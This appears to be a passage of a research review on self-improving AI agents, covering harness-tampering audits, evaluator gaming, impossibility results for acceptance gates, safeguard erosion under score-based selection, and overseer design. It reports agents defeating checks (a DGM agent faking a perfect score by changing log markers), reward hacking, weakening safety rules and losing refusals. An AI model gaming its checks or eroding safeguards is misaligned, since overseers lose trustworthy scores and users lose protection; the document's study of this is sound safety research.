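Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such changes in the published runs of five systems. Nobody had labeled the real changes as honest or not, so they measured the reliability of possible auditors on planted edits. A language model inserted tampering edits into recorded changes, each paired with a harmless edit at the same place, and other models tried to tell them apart. GPT-5.6 Luna, the auditor they chose for its low cost, found 74.9% of the planted tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

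| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings in the final best agent's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness. AFlow searches for better workflows. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the final agent 80 to 100 rounds later.

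The percentages may overstate tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao count any failure in how a system runs, scores, selects, records or passes on its versions, so a record attributed to the wrong run can count as tampering. False alarms also add up when a round contains many edits. If the auditor wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits, it would flag 48% of clean rounds with ten edits each. The actual false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering. The low figure for AFlow also shows that the auditor doesn't flag everything.

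Selecting agents by score doesn't always make reward hacking more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that chose agents by a numerical grade and then tested them on writing GPU programs, a kind of task not used in the selection. Reward hacking became less frequent over successive improved agents. The experiment doesn't identify which changes caused this, but better tools may have made honest solutions easier to find.

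### Why a fixed evaluator wasn't enough for the DGM

The DGM can't edit the code that maintains its archive or selects parents, but Zhang and colleagues still saw evaluator gaming. In the side experiment mentioned earlier, they used the DGM to try to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which a model reports the result of a tool call, such as a test run, that it never made. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real progress. Another scored a perfect 2 by defeating the check while the model kept hallucinating.

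Any rule that prefers the higher score would rank the dishonest agent first. The DGM's archive would at least keep the honest agent, but the developer would still have to notice the problem before promoting the top-scoring agent.

The checking code was outside the agent, but it relied on the agent's own logs. Protecting the evaluator's code is therefore not enough if the agent can change what the evaluator reads. It would be safer for the surrounding system, which the agent can't edit, to record each tool call.

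The problem was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. Hiding them helps but can also hinder improvement. In STOP, for example, the model was less likely to produce substantial improvements when Zelikman and colleagues replaced the scoring function's source code with an English description. Agents that can see how they are scored can work on raising the score more directly, whether honestly or not.

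A hidden check also becomes less secret over time, because each decision to keep or reject a change reveals a little about it, and a self-improving system makes dozens of these decisions. The DGM's proposer reads the official tests for a failed task because they help it suggest useful changes. Hiding the tests would make it harder for the proposer to tailor changes to them, but would also remove that help.

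### Evaluators outside the agent's reach

Self-improving systems differ in which parts of the process the agents can rewrite.

| System | How it proposes changes | How it picks the version to build on | How it scores versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Editable | Partly editable | Fixed |
| DGM | Partly editable | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Editable | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
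| HADA | Editable | Fixed | Partly editable |

STOP's entry in the third column is "partly editable" because the improver contains the line of code that picks the best rewrite. In the DGM, the agents can change how they edit code, but not the procedure that determines what they work on.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) uses an error budget to limit false acceptances over a whole run. It also requires what Wu and colleagues call a protected verification layer, which contains the evaluator, access to the test data, the code for the statistical test, and the record of how much of the error budget the run has used. No candidate may rewrite or bypass any of these.

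The record of how much of the error budget has been used needs as much protection as the evaluator, because SGM's tests get stricter as a run goes on. If a candidate could cause a restart that reset the test count after nine tests, the tenth would be more than 50 times as lenient as it should be. Wu and colleagues therefore require that a restart never silently resets the count.

A developer who wants to change the verification layer has to justify the new version separately, because a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't cover it. Wu and colleagues assume that the layer works as described. The candidates in their experiments were numerical settings and trained image classifiers, which can't edit an evaluator, so the experiments didn't test whether the boundary would hold against an agent that writes code.

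Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, turns similar requirements into rules that a computer can check. The paper describes Antahkarana, an open-source system for running agents. Its gate for self-improvement has five rules:

- It adopts a change only if the change brings a strict, verified gain and passes tests that simulate attacks.
- The program that proposes changes can't edit the acceptance criteria.
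- The system can undo any adopted change in one step.
- It never adopts a change on the strength of old tests alone, so the agent can't tailor itself to a test suite that never changes.
- It measures correctness externally and ignores the model's stated confidence.

Soni checked the rules against all 72 possible inputs in a small model of the gate. He also built five broken versions of the gate, one for each rule, and confirmed that the checker rejected all of them. This is useful because a checker that has never rejected anything may be unable to detect violations.

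The check shows that the gate decides correctly when its inputs are correct. One input is whether the gain is "verified", and the check doesn't test whether the verification was sound. In the DGM's hallucination experiment, a gate that relied on the check would have counted the false score as a verified gain.

Soni also ran the gate on real hardware, where a small model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only inflated the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. Greedy acceptance based on measured accuracy would have rejected both too, so this was an easy test of the gate. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from his own test suite.

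An earlier part of the same system has stronger protection, and its proposer can change only policy rules, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. The proposer writes in a restricted format that has no way to refer to the evaluator, so it can't propose changes to the evaluator. The system can make its rules stricter on its own, but a person must approve any change that loosens them. This is much safer than letting an agent edit arbitrary code and then checking what it touched, but it also rules out most of the improvements that systems like the DGM have found.

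### What stays fixed in Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* describes a version of the DGM that combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that rewrites the code into one program, which can edit all of itself. The DGM, which makes less of the system editable, relies on the assumption that an agent with a better score is also better at editing itself. That assumption fails for a task such as reviewing papers, because better reviewing doesn't help an agent edit code. The new system can improve its rewriting procedure directly.

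There is some evidence that this works. The researchers ran the system on paper reviewing and on designing rewards for training robots, then moved the resulting agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the rewriting part and gave it 50 rounds to improve the task-solving part. Across five runs, the median gain in accuracy was 62 points when they transferred only the rewriting part, 10 points when they transferred only the task-solving part, and zero when they transferred neither. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the 62 points came from fixing the format.

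The language models, the set of tasks, the procedure that evaluates each agent and, in the main experiments, the formula for choosing parents all stay fixed. The agents can't change how the outer loop selects or scores versions, and they never see the final test tasks.

The researchers give two reasons for these limits. Fixing the parent selection makes the experiment easier to interpret, because they can attribute gains to the agents' self-modification. Keeping the outer loop fixed also makes the system more stable and safer, but limits how much it can modify itself. They consider an editable outer loop a promising next step and report preliminary results in which the system changed its own parent selection.

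A bad parent-selection rule wastes rounds, but the scores still show how well the agents performed. If the agents could edit the evaluator, the scores would no longer be reliable evidence of performance, or of whether the new evaluator was better than the old one.

The paper acknowledges that the agents can tailor themselves to the tasks that guide the search, even with a fixed evaluator. Some agents also wrote their own code to track performance across generations and stored notes about which versions had worked best. These records don't affect the official score, but they influence what the agents try next, and the agents can edit them.

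This may explain a puzzling result in the audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao, who placed 59% of their Hyperagents findings in code that does evaluation. They classified code by its function, regardless of which part of the system it belonged to, so these findings could include the agents' own tracking code. The findings don't show that any agent reached the protected evaluator.

HADA, the system for evolving optimizers, separates agents from their tests less strictly. Yu and colleagues treat each optimizer as a software project that includes its own training and testing code, and their agents may edit the project's files. An agent could therefore raise an optimizer's score by changing the code that tests it. Moving the testing code out of the project would prevent this without restricting the optimizer's design.

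### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, the gate would make mistakes even if it were fully protected and the developer had a perfect definition of improvement.

Their gate is a program $V$ that receives the current agent $p$ and a candidate $q$. It always finishes and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. Ideally it would be sound (it never accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement) and complete (it never rejects one that is). According to the theorem, no such program can be both.

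The proof uses a very simple definition of quality. An agent has a true score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a true score of 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be an agent that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Suppose a perfect gate $V$ exists. Now construct a candidate $q$ that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate's decision implies:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q)$$

A standard result in computer science, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. There are two possibilities:

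1. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$. The gate has accepted a non-improvement.
2. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is better than $p$. The gate has rejected an improvement.

The gate is wrong either way, so a perfect gate can't exist.

Several obvious repairs fail. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it may err up to a third of the time. A computer could work through every possible sequence of those choices and take the more likely decision, which would give a perfect gate without randomness, and the theorem rules that out. Hiding the gate makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Asking the gate only to find one improvement among the proposals, instead of judging each one correctly, also fails. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person's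 judgment isn't a computer program of this kind.

A gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is sound if its axioms are correct, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate based on proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. SGM makes a similar tradeoff, using statistics to limit false acceptances but guaranteeing nothing about the improvements it rejects.

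Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof methods are old and that the basic theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide nontrivial questions about the behavior of all other programs. Their theorem also concerns the worst case. It rules out a universal solution, but it is little help in estimating how often a particular gate will fail. In each case of gaming described above, the score measured something slightly different from what the developers wanted, and no candidate ran the gate inside itself.

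### Limits that restore the guarantees

The guarantees hold again if the developer sets three limits in advance: how many steps each candidate may run, how many candidates the proposer may suggest, and how long it may take to produce each one. The gate can then run every candidate up to the step limit and pick the first that beats the current agent. It never accepts a candidate that fails to raise the score within the step limit, and it always finds one that does if the proposer has suggested one.

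The troublesome candidate no longer works because it has to run the gate before it can answer. The gate runs each candidate up to the step limit, so running the whole gate takes more steps than the limit allows, and the candidate scores 0.

Most self-improving agents already have time limits and a fixed number of rounds. But the guarantee assumes that the gate can calculate each score exactly, and a language-model agent's benchmark score varies from run to run. A developer would still need a statistical test to account for this variation.

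The guarantee also covers only the score within the limit, which can rise while true performance falls. Moser and colleagues prove this by constructing an example. With ten tasks, the starting agent can solve all ten but takes too long on each, so its score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task and unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. The gate correctly accepted every update by its own measure, because each one raised the score.

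Nothing in this example involves cheating or refers to the gate. A similar trade could occur in any system that scores agents under a time limit, such as the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which allows 300 seconds per problem. Moser and colleagues suggest testing the agent occasionally with a much higher limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the gap could grow if the proposer learned when those tests take place.

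### When the test is wrong and the agent is honest

A faulty benchmark can also penalize an agent that does what the developer wants. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified for the DGM because human reviewers had filtered it, and they describe all its tasks as solvable. By the count in OpenAI's later audit, about 82 of the 500 are faulty. An agent that correctly fixes the bug in one of those tasks may get no credit, and a greedy rule may then discard the change that made the fix possible.

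Faulty tests also make real improvements harder to detect. If neither version of an agent ever passes the 82 faulty tasks, a change that adds 10 points on the remaining tasks adds only 8.4 points on the full benchmark. The number of tasks needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the smaller gain would take about 40% more tasks.

Some candidates may pass the faulty tests for the wrong reasons. Two versions of an agent share whatever solutions their model has memorized, but a change to the prompt could make the model rely on them more. That would raise the score without making the agent better at fixing new bugs. Ambiguous tasks seem to encourage other shortcuts. In *EvilGenie*, all the models gamed the tests far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only 9 of the 154 problems were ambiguous.

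Protecting the evaluator doesn't fix faulty tests, so the developer needs to be able to correct them while the agent can't change them. Scores from before and after a correction aren't comparable, so the developer has to grade the earlier versions again. On a benchmark like SWE-bench, if the system saved each agent's proposed fixes, the developer only has to run the corrected tests on them. Regrading is especially useful with an archive, because a version that the faulty tests undervalued is still available as a parent. A greedy system that deletes rejected versions would have to find the lost improvement again.

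## Safeguards that score-based acceptance removes

Even when an evaluator is correct and out of the agent's reach, an acceptance rule that relies on it can remove the agent's safeguards. Safeguards use time, tokens and steps, which can lower a score that counts solved tasks. The score does not measure the harm that safeguards prevent, so deleting one can look like an improvement. A developer can add tests for harm, but when safeguards overlap, these tests may not detect that one was removed because the others still block the harm.

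Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, call such a deletion masked. For this October 2026 preprint, they ran 411 improvement loops in two simulated environments under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of the loops, the only change proposed in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, and they recorded whether the rule accepted it. This design shows how acceptance rules behave when every proposed change deletes a safeguard, but not how often real proposers suggest such deletions.

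### Four overlapping safeguards and their margin

The first environment, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps such as Gmail and Venmo. The agent keeps notes that contain login details. In the tasks designed to test for harm, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working login, and a program flags any use of that user's account. The starting harness has four written safeguards:

- **Owner labels:** every note names the person it belongs to.
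- **Credential check:** the agent uses a login from its notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- **Account check:** after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the requester's.
- **General rule:** the agent uses only the requester's credentials and never acts for anyone else.

So and colleagues measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model. They call a harness protected if the agent misuses credentials in at most 5% of runs on the harm tasks. The margin of a protected harness is the smallest number of its safeguards that would have to fail before it stopped being protected:

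$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\; h(T') > 0.05\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the set of safeguards in the harness, $T'$ is what remains after some of them fail, and $h$ is the harm rate.

With all four safeguards, the margin is 2 because no single failure takes the harm rate above 5%, but it reaches 5.8% if the owner labels and the credential check both fail. That is only slightly above 5%, and the flagging program counts a lookup that the account check requires as misuse. If it didn't count that lookup, the margin would be 3.

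The table tracks one loop, which accepted a deletion if the score rose and the harm tasks in the batch showed no new harm.

| Round | Deleted safeguard | Safeguards left | Harm rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 4 | 0% | 2 |
| 1 | Account check | 3 | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | Owner labels | 2 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | General rule | 1 | 0.8% | 1 |

In the five remaining rounds, the rule blocked deletion of the credential check, the only safeguard left. The final harness still met the 5% safety standard, but it had no other safeguard if that check failed.

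The batch was unlikely to reveal new harm because only about four of its 40 tasks test for it. Across all masked deletions, the new version caused harm where the old one didn't in about 1.6% of runs. At that rate, four harm tasks would reveal a new case about 6% of the time. If the rate were 0.8%, a developer would need about 200 harm tasks to have an 80% chance of seeing at least one new case.

### Deletions that pass by chance

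In AppWorld, deleting a safeguard had almost no effect on the number of tasks that DeepSeek solved. Greedy acceptance still kept 48% of the proposed deletions, mostly by chance. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards at all. Their final harnesses solved 35.8% of new tasks without a harm trap, compared with 40.0% for the starting harness, so losing the safeguards did not improve performance on those tasks.

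A paired significance test at the 5% level accepted 4% of the deletions, and none of the six loops that used it ended unprotected. But the test has no error budget for the whole run, and So and colleagues project that a loop using it would have a 19% chance of being unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200. In their simulation, adding an error budget for the whole run reduces this risk to nearly zero.

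This caution also makes the test reject most small improvements. When an edit truly raised the score by 7.5 points, the paired test accepted it in 8% of decisions, while greedy acceptance kept it in 96%. Relaxing the test's error level from 5% to 20% raised its acceptance of that edit to 54%, but the test then also accepted 17% of masked deletions. The error budget would make the test so strict by round 64 that it would accept a real gain of 27.5 points only 4% of the time.

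### Deletions that raise the score

The second environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations service in which the agent clears old cache and lock entries. Some tickets tempt it to delete an entry still in use. One of the four safeguards tells the agent to ask the entry's owner first, and for DeepSeek this is the only one that is enough on its own. When the agent has three steps per ticket, asking uses a step it needs for the work. DeepSeek solved all ordinary tickets without safeguards and 30% with all four.

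Here the paired test offered much less protection. Across the three models for which asking the owner was the only sufficient safeguard, the test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete that safeguard from the full set. Four of six loops with DeepSeek ended unprotected, as did all six with GPT-6.1 Sol. The test was correct that the deletions raised the score.

So and colleagues borrow two terms from population genetics for these cases. A safeguard lost to noise is lost to drift, and one lost because its removal helps the agent solve tasks is lost to selection. Both follow from one quantity,

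$$z = \frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

where $g$ is the true gain from the deletion, $n$ the number of tasks in the batch and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on one task. Greedy acceptance keeps the deletion with probability of roughly $\Phi(z)$, and the paired test with roughly $\Phi(z - 1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $z = 0$, which is pure drift, the probabilities are 50% and 5%. At $z = 3$, they are 99.9% and 91%, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

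Because $z$ grows with $n$, a larger batch makes the test more likely to delete a safeguard that lowers task success only slightly. In an experiment to check this, the agent had four steps, so that the safeguards did not lower task success, and some owners were then made never to reply. When the safeguards lowered task success by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected under paired tests on 20 tasks, and all six lost their protection under tests on 40 tasks.

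If the new version loses no tasks, this paired test needs at least five wins, because five in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. A 15-point gain gives about three wins in 20 tasks and six in 40. With 120-task batches, five of six loops lost protection over a score difference of only 3 points. This result is less certain because the 120 tasks included many repeats from a pool of 60, and counting each task once would have reversed some of the acceptances.

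More tasks normally make an acceptance test better, but if the score leaves out the harm that safeguards prevent, a more sensitive test also accepts more deletions of them. An error budget doesn't fix this. In the three-step simulation of OpsSim, a loop with one still had a 60% chance of losing protection within 64 rounds. A developer might reasonably drop a safeguard that blocks most of the agent's work, but the loop makes that choice without counting the harm.

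### What happens under a weaker model

Lost margin does no harm until something else fails. This can happen when the developer moves the harness to a different model, for instance to save money. On a new set of tasks, the harness from the loop in the table misused credentials in 2.5% of runs under DeepSeek and 57.5% of runs under Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

The next table compares the rules over six AppWorld loops each. The last two columns give results on new tasks. The starting harness solved 40% of the ordinary ones.

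| Acceptance rule | Loops ending unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, audit with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

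The 120-run audit kept every harness protected under DeepSeek, but most of them ended with a margin of only 1. The audit works much better when safeguards don't overlap. In a version of OpsSim where exactly one safeguard blocked each kind of harm, it rejected all 23 deletions that had passed the greedy test.

Safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another. Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner labels. Misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs with final harnesses that kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 runs with those that lacked the labels. Nothing in the loops favored the labels over the credential check, since DeepSeek was just as safe with either.

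The practical risk depends on which model the developer switches to. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would choose it for this work. Under two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the paired test and the other rules differed by only 2.5 points for harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek.

### When a language model writes the edits

In the other 18 loops, DeepSeek was free to rewrite the harness and was told to make it cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often weakened the wording. One rewrite told the agent to check the account after login only when the note's owner was "uncertain or not clearly you", whereas the original required the check every time. The new wording lets the agent skip the check when it is wrongly sure of the owner, which is the dangerous case. When this check was the only safeguard,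 the agent misused credentials in 63% of runs with the new wording, compared with 38% with the original.

So and colleagues examined ten accepted edits to the safety text and found that seven relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points on average, so they were accepted partly because of real gains and not just luck. The instruction to cut costs presumably encouraged edits that relaxed checks.

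They also ran the unmodified prompt optimizer GEPA three times, scoring it only on task success. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but two had rewritten the template for the agent's notes into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still followed the rules over this instruction, so no harm resulted. With Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the starting harness.

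A language model that compared the safeguards before and after found all four intact in both harnesses. The results show that a developer can't rely on checking only the text of the safety rules, though three runs with a handful of harmful events can't establish a rate.

### Freezing safeguards or testing without them

The simplest remedy is to stop the loop from editing the safety text, which So and colleagues tried in four of the free-rewriting loops. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other rule in that experiment, and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs under Qwen3-30B. One harness still contained an added tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks.

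In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six loops protected. The final harnesses solved ordinary tickets at a rate 5 points lower than the greedy ones. Freezing a single safeguard works well if the developer knows which one matters, but this varies by model.

The other remedy is to test each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time, and accept it only if every reduced version is still protected. In the loop shown in the first table, this rule would have allowed the first deletion, because the harm rate stays at or below 2.5% when any one of the three remaining safeguards is removed. It would have rejected the second deletion, which left only the credential check and the general rule, because the harm rate without the credential check is 16.7%.

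Such a test keeps some redundancy without anyone having to decide which safeguard is essential. However, it takes 30 extra runs per safeguard and can greatly reduce performance. In OpsSim with three steps, it kept every loop protected but reduced success on ordinary tickets from 100% to 65%, because the agent had to keep three slow safeguards. It also failed to stop rewording, and the credential check became weaker in all three free-rewriting loops that used the test.

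### How far these results generalize

Both environments have one kind of harm and four safeguards, so every combination can be tested, but this leaves out most of the complexity of a real harness. So and colleagues fixed their predictions before running each round of experiments. Of the 177 predictions, 113 held, 9 held in part, 49 failed and 6 could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held, and none of the misses reversed a claim. Some missed because an effect was stronger than predicted.

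A safeguard also matters less if the model would avoid the harm without it. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the researchers deleted the instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a customer's data. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. Score-based acceptance would not favor keeping that instruction, and its absence would show only if the developer switched to a model that didn't ask without being told to.

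### Safety decline in other self-evolving agents

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured agents' safety before and after several kinds of self-improvement. One agent, SE-Agent, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts in memory, while its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed frozen. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any memories and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

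Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the starting level. The comparison doesn't show whether the content of the memories caused the drop or whether any long block of coding advice would have had a similar effect.

In a second case, the workflow-search system AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a coding workflow and kept the version that solved the most programming problems. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and chose one, but it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. The score measured coding ability correctly, but the test problems included no harmful requests.

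*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated personal assistant that could update its instructions, memory or tools after ordinary tasks with a control copy that could not. The assistant received feedback on whether it had completed a task, but none on safety. In one case it wrote a tool that removed private information only on request, instead of by default.

On the final safety tests, the evolving agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases and the copies in none, while task completion rose from 35.7% to 47.2%. The zero is mostly a result of the method, because an automatic search rewrote the tasks to find cases where only the evolving agent behaved unsafely. Across all the task versions the search tried, which is a fairer comparison, the evolving agents behaved unsafely 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). Even this gap may be too large,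 since the search was looking for such differences, but it suggests that much of the unsafe behavior came from the underlying models and some from self-improvement.

### Acceptance rules that include safety

One response is to make safety a condition of acceptance. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, describe a system that evolves an agent's safety harness, made up of its system prompt, safety rules, a memory of past failures and a policy for using tools. A candidate $H'$ replaces the incumbent $H$ only if

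$$S(H') > S(H) \quad\text{and}\quad U(H') \ge U(H)$$

where $S$ is the safety score and $U$ the score for useful work. A separate check first rejects edits that seem to exploit the evaluator or remove abilities unnecessarily.

This rule reverses the usual priority by rejecting edits that only make the agent better at its tasks. It should also reject the deletion of a masked safeguard, because that doesn't make the agent measurably safer. But Qu and colleagues compare raw scores without a significance test, so noise can let a useless or slightly harmful edit through. If the two scores varied independently, an edit with no effect would pass roughly one time in four. An edit could also add one strong safeguard and drop a redundant one, and the score would reflect only the gain.

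The system evolved on 15 tasks, each in a normal version and under five kinds of attack, and was tested on 185 others from the same benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 8.6% with the starting harness to 5.5%, while useful work under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests, refusals rose from 78.4% to 86.4%. Restoring the original version of any one of the four parts raised the attack success rate by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, so each part gave some protection that the others didn't.

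Safety checks can apply when an agent uses a stored change as well as when it saves one. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. All 21 tested combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over to a new session. Their SafeEvolve method checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and useful work during learning stayed within 0.4 points. The second check matters because a procedure that was harmless in the task that produced it can cause harm in a later one.

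Soni uses fixed safety rules instead of a score. Over six releases of Antahkarana, he re-ran the checks for the system's original safety rules and recorded whether each rule still held unmodified. Such a check can catch a masked deletion because it fails when a listed rule no longer holds, even if other safeguards would still prevent the harm. It doesn't protect unlisted safeguards, such as the wording of the note template that GEPA rewrote.

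## What happens after acceptance

Most self-improving systems keep some bad changes, and several do so on purpose. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) stores almost any agent that can still edit code, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) stores every agent it makes. Their developers can accept this because a weak agent in an archive has little chance to do damage when it runs for a limited time on test problems and nobody depends on its work. The harm from an accepted change therefore depends largely on where the changed agent runs, who watches it and who uses its output.

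### How the DGM contains its agents

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent, including those editing themselves, inside a sandbox with strict limits on time and computing resources. The agents had limited network access and could not change the host machine. According to the description of their shell tool, they could install common software packages from a mirror but could not reach the internet.

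The changes were also narrow in scope. An agent could edit its own Python code, and the only goal was a better score on coding benchmarks. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues also include "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement. Taken literally, that would let agents edit their own tests, which doesn't fit the rest of the paper, so it is probably loose wording.

The researchers monitored scores and code changes and found no harmful or malicious behavior. But they did not approve each change, and evaluation ran "without any human intervention", so a new agent could become a parent before anyone had read its code. The later audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao flagged possible tampering in most of the DGM's rounds. Even allowing for false alarms, this is a reason not to assume the researchers' search was exhaustive.

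The archive records each agent's code changes, scores and parent, so anyone reviewing a run afterwards can trace any agent back to the starting one and restore any earlier version. Someone deciding whether to use the best SWE-bench agent could skip the other branches and read only the changes that led to it, which fill about 14 pages of the paper's appendix.

Even a short lineage needs careful review. In the experiment on made-up tool results, the agent with the false perfect score was only two modifications away from the starting agent. Its last change replaced the markers the check relied on with a new log format, with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know how the check worked would probably have mistaken this for routine cleanup.

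Nobody deployed the agents, which was the strongest protection. Zhang and colleagues also planned to sandbox the released code by default and to leave out any component that grants elevated system access. They are confident that their own work was never unsafe, but write that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. For future systems, they suggest including a part that can evaluate and halt the rest and that the agents can't modify.

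### An overseer that the agent can edit

Robeyns and colleagues gave SICA an overseer, a language model that monitors the agent while it works. Every 30 seconds by default, and after key events, the overseer receives a record of which agents and sub-agents are running, what they have written and which tools they have used. It can send an agent a message, or cancel its run if the agent has strayed far from the task or seems stuck. The overseer can use a different model from the agent it monitors, and people can follow the same events through a web interface.

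The overseer judges how a run is going, not whether an edit was an improvement. It is also part of SICA's code, which the agent may rewrite. Overseer calls cost money, and a quarter of SICA's score rewards low cost, so a version with a weaker overseer could score higher, and the score would not reflect any loss of safety.

Robeyns and colleagues consider this monitoring a strong safeguard because the model's weights are frozen, which makes it difficult for the model to hide messages in its written reasoning. They say monitoring alone is clearly inadequate for systems that also retrain the model. They suggest that developers could add safety tests to the benchmarks and require each agent to pass those tests before it makes the next edit. Their own benchmarks mainly measured ability.

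### AlphaEvolve's changes in production

A search can run by itself once a programmer has set it up. At the end, people may take one program out of the database and use it, while the mediocre ones stay there. A sandbox offers no protection once people rely on the result. Google has relied on one of AlphaEvolve's results since at least the spring of 2024.

One program that Google did put into use helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in the company's data centers. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google had used the program for more than a year and that it recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. They also note that engineers can interpret, debug, predict and easily deploy a rule written in readable code. These advantages matter mostly after acceptance. If jobs started piling up on certain machines, an engineer could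 find the line responsible and change it.

AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in Verilog, a language for describing chips, and removed bits that the circuit didn't need. The new version had to pass a more exact check, which verified that it still worked correctly, and Google added it to the design of an upcoming TPU. The stricter check suits the greater risk, because Google can replace a scheduling rule with a software update but can't correct a circuit in chips it has already made.

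In a May 2026 progress report, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, as saying that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs was counterintuitive but so efficient that it went into the next generation of TPUs. Engineers' intuition would be a poor test of such a design, so formal verification matters more. Novikov and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with a 20% cut in write amplification in Spanner, a Google database. Write amplification is the amount of data the system writes to storage relative to the amount in the original request.

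All these figures come from Google, which built AlphaEvolve, and both posts cover only successes. Neither post reports who approved the changes, how many proposals engineers rejected, or whether Google ever had to withdraw a change. The posts show that results can go through further checks after the search and that Google measures some of them in use, but they are weak evidence of how strict its approval process is.

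### An agent that changes its tools during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that modifies itself while it works. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives a language model a command shell and no other tools. The agent can write more tools as scripts, such as a search command that skips irrelevant folders and shows at most 20 matches. After every step, a prompt reminds the model to consider whether another tool would help.

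A new tool doesn't have to pass an acceptance test. The model chooses to write it, runs it and receives the output, but nothing compares the agent's performance with and without the tool. The model can repair or abandon a tool that visibly fails. Some tools also check for errors, such as a file editor that prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. A tool that ran smoothly but returned misleading results would stay in use until the model detected the problem.

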